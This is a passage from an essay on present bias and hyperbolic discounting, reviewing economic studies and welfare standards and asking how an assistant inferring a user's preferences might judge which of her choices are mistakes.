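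Some of the evidence is consistent with poor foresight. Gabaix and Laibson cite an experiment by Imas, Kuhn and Mironova in which people who had an extra hour to think before dividing up tedious work chose more patiently, though the hour might also have given a temptation time to fade. The earlier experiment with Greek letters and Tetris is harder to explain by poor foresight, because the people who chose to be bound by their early decisions were those who had cut their planned work the most.

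### Rewards that are hard to calculate

Even if Maya can picture a reward perfectly, working out what it is worth today may be hard. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, tested whether this difficulty alone produces the hyperbolic curve. They asked 500 people to value delayed payments, such as $50 in 12 months. They also asked the same people to value payments with no delay, such as $50 "shrunk" 12 times, by 4 per cent each time, and paid immediately. This payment is worth $30.64 to anyone, however impatient, and people who valued it differently stood to lose money.

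People's answers about shrinking payments formed almost the same curve as their answers about delayed ones. They undervalued payments that had shrunk a few times and overvalued those that had shrunk many times. With real delays, the annual discount rate implied by their answers fell by 5.6 percentage points for each extra year. With shrinking, it fell by 4.8 points for every 12 extra rounds, which is 86 per cent as much. Fitting the quasi-hyperbolic model to the answers about shrinking gave a β of 0.85, which would normally count as clear present bias, although these payments involved no delay. People's answers to matching questions about delay and shrinking had a correlation of 0.34.

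In other experiments, Enke and colleagues asked people how sure they were of their answers and repeated some of the questions. About 60 per cent of the repeated answers changed. Among answers that people were sure of and did not change, impatience fell with longer delays by a tenth as much as it did among the rest. Making the questions harder also made the discount curve more hyperbolic. One group had 25 seconds to choose between amounts of money written like (4 × 8/2) + (8 × 9/2) − 12, which is $40.

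But difficulty doesn't explain everything. When Enke and colleagues moved both payments four or six months later and kept the gap between them the same, the implied annual rate fell by 4.2 points. The equivalent change to the shrinking questions raised it by 3.8 points. In two further experiments with real delays, the rate fell by 3.1 and 4.1 points, and the drop was unrelated to how unsure people were. So people seem to give the present some special weight, though much less than the shape of the curve suggests. An observer who estimates β from that shape will overestimate people's present bias. Asking people about the same pair of dates again as those dates approach, as the experiments on tedious work did, largely avoids the problem.

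### Rewards per day

Biologists often assume that foraging animals, which face similar choices again and again, try to get the most reward per unit of time. *The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, 2025) shows that maximizing this rate can look like hyperbolic discounting. Suppose that whenever Maya collects a reward, a day passes before her next opportunity. If she always takes 10 at once, she earns 10 per day. If she always waits a day for 15, she earns 15 every two days, or 7.5 per day. If both waits were ten days longer, the smaller reward would bring in 10/11 per day and the larger one 15/12, so the larger one would be better. All four rates equal the values that a hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 would give these rewards.

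If on day 10 she counts only the time still to come, she again compares 10 with 7.5, so she abandons any plan to wait and takes the smaller reward. If she also counts the ten days already spent, she waits.

Real animals do seem to miscount time. According to Sutlief and colleagues, they are close to optimal when deciding whether to accept a single offer, but too impatient when choosing between a small reward soon and a larger one later. Sutlief and colleagues attribute this to animals and people giving too little weight to the time they spend outside the pursuit they are considering. If so, the impatience is a mistake about time and doesn't reflect what Maya wants.

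The theories differ in whether Maya abandons a plan to wait, and in what would remove the pattern:

| Explanation | Does she abandon the plan? | What would remove the pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Present bias | Yes | A binding choice made in advance |
| Unknown risk of loss | No | Knowing the risk |
| Unknown date of arrival | Yes, and she may gain by it | Knowing the date |
| Poor foresight | Yes | A clearer picture of the later reward |
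| Difficult calculation | No | Having someone else do the sums |
| Reward per day | Only if she ignores the days already spent | Counting all the time involved |

A survey on a single day can't distinguish between these explanations, because discounting is steep at first under all of them. Following the same person until the rewards arrive and trying the remedies in the last column can help. Several explanations may hold for one person. An assistant that wrongly assumed present bias might lock Maya into a plan when she only needed a calculator.

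### When today's self and tomorrow's disagree

Suppose the assistant has ruled out the other explanations and Maya is present-biased. She prefers 15 on day 11 until day 10 arrives, and then prefers 10 immediately. Economists often settle such conflicts with the *long-run standard*, ranking her options by her own preferences but with β set to 1. By this standard, she should wait. The argument for this standard is that she prefers waiting on each of the ten days before day 10, and changes her mind only on day 10.

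But being outnumbered doesn't make her wrong. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, give arguments for both sides. One could trust the earlier choice because Maya makes it at a distance from temptation, or the later one because people properly appreciate a reward only in the moment and over-intellectualise it beforehand. Asking Maya in advance which choice should count won't settle this, because she would again be answering from a distance.

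Bernheim and Rangel (2009) propose a more cautious standard, under which an analyst ignores a choice only if there is evidence that the person misunderstood her options. For example, American visitors to Britain sometimes look left before stepping into the road, although they know that the traffic comes from the right. Their stepping out doesn't show that they want to be hit. Evidence of misunderstanding can come from a test of what the person knew or from neuroscience. In earlier work on addiction, Bernheim and Rangel argued that drug use damages the brain's ability to forecast rewards when the user sees something associated with the drug. They therefore disregard choices made in the presence of such cues and rely on those made away from them.

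Among the choices that remain, one option is better than another only if the person never chooses the worse one when both are available. Maya sometimes chooses 10 over 15 and sometimes chooses 15 over 10, so the standard doesn't rank them. An assistant that followed this standard would have no grounds for overruling her on either day.

Because of this caution, Bernheim and Rangel's standard can rank very few distant rewards, as they prove for sophisticated present-biased people. Suppose β = 0.6 and δ = 1. A reward of 1,600 on day 11 ought to be better than 10 on day 10, but Maya could still choose the 10. Imagine that on day 10 someone will offer her 961 at once instead of the 1,600, which will then seem worth only 960. On day 9 someone will offer her slightly more than 0.6 × 961 at once, and so on back to day 1, when she will accept about 9.7. On day 0 she foresees that choosing the 1,600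 would get her only this 9.7, which is worth 5.8 to her now. The 10 on day 10 is worth 6, so she commits to it. Because she would choose the 10 in that situation, the standard can't rank the 1,600 above it.

Bernheim and Rangel reply by leaving out choices that people make in stages, on the grounds that these don't reflect a single point of view. For ordinary saving problems, where Maya can move spending smoothly between dates, the best plan is then the one she would choose at the start. If the first period is short, this comes close to the long-run standard. But the assistant has to accept a further judgement about which choices count, and that judgement isn't based on any misunderstanding.

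### Whether there is an inner preference to find

The long-run standard and most methods of preference inference assume that people have consistent preferences underneath their biases. Horter and colleagues, for example, explicitly assume that people hold true preferences that a bias may obscure. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) object in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent* that this treats a person as a perfectly rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell. Psychologists have plenty of evidence about the shell, but the rationality of the agent inside is an assumption.

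In an experiment by Read and van Leeuwen, workers chose a free snack for delivery a week later. They were more likely to choose something unhealthy, such as a Mars bar rather than an apple, if they chose in the late afternoon, when most were hungrier. The time of day is a poor reason to want a different snack next week, so some of them seem to have made a mistake. But we can't tell from this whether the apple or the Mars bar is the right choice. In another experiment, students who had just been given a mug valued it at $7.12, while students choosing between a mug and money valued it at $3.12. Even if we could remove whatever caused the difference, there may be no third number that the mug was really worth to them.

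Infante and colleagues accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. If two companies sell the same electricity and a customer picks the more expensive one because the tariffs are confusing, we can safely assume she would rather pay less. An observer can rank these options by price without knowing her tastes, but would need to know them to rank apples and Mars bars.

*The econ within or the econ above* defends inner preferences. It argues that a purified preference can be what we get when we require a person's attitudes to fit together, so it need not belong to a hidden agent who reasons perfectly. This avoids the strange psychology, but Maya could become consistent by always waiting for the 15 or by always taking the 10, and consistency alone doesn't favour either.

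*Behavioral Welfare Economics* defends Bernheim and Rangel's approach on different grounds. The approach defines what is good for people directly by what they choose, so it needs no assumptions about underlying objectives, but it does require deciding what the options are. If Maya enjoys a treat more when she takes it spontaneously, then "a treat chosen today" and "a treat chosen yesterday" are different options, and her choices don't conflict. But if options are defined this way, a treat that an assistant chooses for her is different from any she chose herself, so her own choices would give the assistant no guidance. Bernheim and Rangel recognise this problem and therefore treat the time of choice as a circumstance rather than part of the treat, while acknowledging that other people might draw the line elsewhere.

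If Infante and colleagues are right, an IRL observer sometimes has no single true reward function to recover, even with more data. The observer could still report that Maya prefers 25 tomorrow to 10 today no matter when she is asked, and leave the ranking of 10 and 15 open.

### Beliefs that facts can correct

Overconfidence is easier to call a mistake than hyperbolic discounting is. The gym members overestimated how often they would go, and they would presumably have agreed once they saw the records. If Maya takes 10 today and wishes tomorrow that she had waited for 15, she hasn't discovered that she got any fact wrong, because she already knew that 15 was more than 10.

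We still have to be careful about the facts, as the studies of people who rate themselves above average showed. But false beliefs that benefit the people who hold them are the main difficulty.

Suppose Maya believes she has a 90 per cent chance of finishing her half-marathon. This belief makes her train hard, and her actual chance is then 60 per cent. If she knew that, she would be discouraged and train less, and her chance would drop to 40 per cent. Finishing is worth 10 to her, and she would give up 1 to avoid the extra training, so the false belief makes her better off by 1 on average. But it also leads her to pay 8 for a non-refundable trip that is worth 10 to her if she finishes and nothing otherwise. She thinks the trip is worth 9 on average, but it is worth 6, so she loses 2.

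By Bernheim and Rangel's test, buying the trip is a mistake because she has misjudged what she is buying. She also trains hard because of this error, but there seems to be little reason to talk her out of training. An assistant could suggest a refundable ticket, which would limit the damage without discouraging her. If she asked about her real chances and the assistant kept quiet, it would be deceiving her.

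She might also enjoy feeling confident. An observer would then have to count the belief as both an error and something she values, as with the participants who may have bet on themselves for pleasure. The assistant could ask whether she wants an honest estimate before giving her one, but her answer would be an imperfect test of what she wants, because someone who expects good news is more likely to say yes.

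### Asking people to judge their own choices

If no theory can settle which choices are mistakes, asking the person who made them may help. We can ask in several ways, and each tends to go wrong in its own way.

**Informing people** works best when the problem is a false belief or a difficult calculation. Gabaix and Laibson cite a study by Liebman and Luttmer, who explained to older workers how delaying their American state pension would increase it. A year later, early retirement was four percentage points lower than it would otherwise have been. If people change their choice when they learn a fact, the old choice probably depended on not knowing it. How people respond to advice is weaker evidence. Enke and Graeber found in *Cognitive Uncertainty in Intertemporal Choice* that people who were nervous about making mistakes were twice as likely to follow expert advice to be more patient. They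 may have realised that patience suited them better, or been glad to let an expert decide.

**Showing people their inconsistency** lets them say which choice they stand by. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked people which rules of consistent choice they wanted to follow, showed them where their own choices between gambles had broken those rules, and let them revise either the choices or the rules they had picked. Many changed their choices to fit the rules, which is good evidence that they regarded those choices as mistakes.

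A revision is harder to interpret when the inconsistency is a change of mind over time. People may not think they have to want on Wednesday what they wanted on Sunday. Their revision may also depend on when they are asked. If Maya sees her two conflicting answers on day 9, she may well settle on the 15, but if she sees them on day 10, she may settle on the 10. The test would be convincing only if she made the same revision on both days.

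Asking people in advance removes the pull of an immediate reward, but other influences remain. The workers who chose snacks a week ahead were still affected by how hungry they were when asked. An assistant that asks Maya in advance should at least ask her more than once, when she is in different moods.

**Asking afterwards** has the opposite bias to asking in the moment. In the earlier example, a midnight video gives Maya 1 unit of pleasure and then 1.5 units of tiredness the next day. By morning only the tiredness is left, so she regrets watching. But she might regret it just as much if the video had given her 2 units of pleasure and been worth the tiredness. Bernheim and Rangel point out that choices can't reveal how much people care about their own past, because nobody can choose it. Her general satisfaction isn't a neutral measure either. Infante and colleagues cite evidence that people's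 judgements of how happy they are depend on what they are thinking about at the time.

The assistant can learn whether Maya distrusts her later choices by offering her a commitment that restricts them, provided that it also offers the opposite restriction, as in the study of gym contracts. A naive Maya would see no need for either.

These weaknesses differ enough that the answers are stronger evidence together than separately. If Maya says in several moods that she would wait, still says so after seeing the sums, and turns down a contract that would commit her to the smaller reward, the case for helping her wait is fairly strong. But that case depends on what she says about herself, and if someone never answers such questions, the assistant has only their behaviour to go on.

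### The midnight video

Suppose an assistant can switch off Maya's video player at midnight. As before, her present bias makes one more video worth +0.1 to her at that moment. It would also be worth +0.1 to a contented Maya who has no present bias and loses only 0.9 to tiredness. Both would watch the same videos, so the assistant can't tell from the viewing which Maya it has.

By the long-run standard, the video leaves the tempted Maya worse off by 0.5 and the contented Maya better off by 0.1. The assistant risks serving temptation if it leaves the player on and being needlessly paternalistic if it switches it off. If nothing else matters, it should switch the player off whenever the chance that she is tempted is above one in six. It would then interfere with as many as five contented people for every one it helped.

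Now suppose that being overruled by a machine makes either Maya worse off by 0.3, through annoyance and lost independence. The assistant should then step in only if the chance that she is tempted is above two in three. We can't tell from her viewing record whether this loss is 0.3 or zero, and it may depend on what she has asked for. Moore and colleagues treat a missed nudge as worse than an unnecessary one, which is reasonable for someone who has installed a physiotherapy app but much less so for someone who has only opened a video site.

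The assistant could instead offer her, at noon, a lock that takes 0.2 units of effort to remove. The tempted Maya accepts because she wants to be in bed by midnight, and the contented Maya declines. At midnight, removing the lock isn't worth the effort for an ordinary video, but it is for a film that gives her 2 units of pleasure. By the long-run standard she is right to watch the film, since she comes out ahead by 2 − 1.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

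A naive Maya may decline the lock because she expects to go to bed anyway. Offering it also favors her preference at noon over her preference at midnight, which Infante and colleagues would want the assistant to justify. But even by her valuation at midnight, the lock can't harm her much. If she removes it, she loses 0.2, and if she leaves it on, she misses a video worth less than 0.2 to her.
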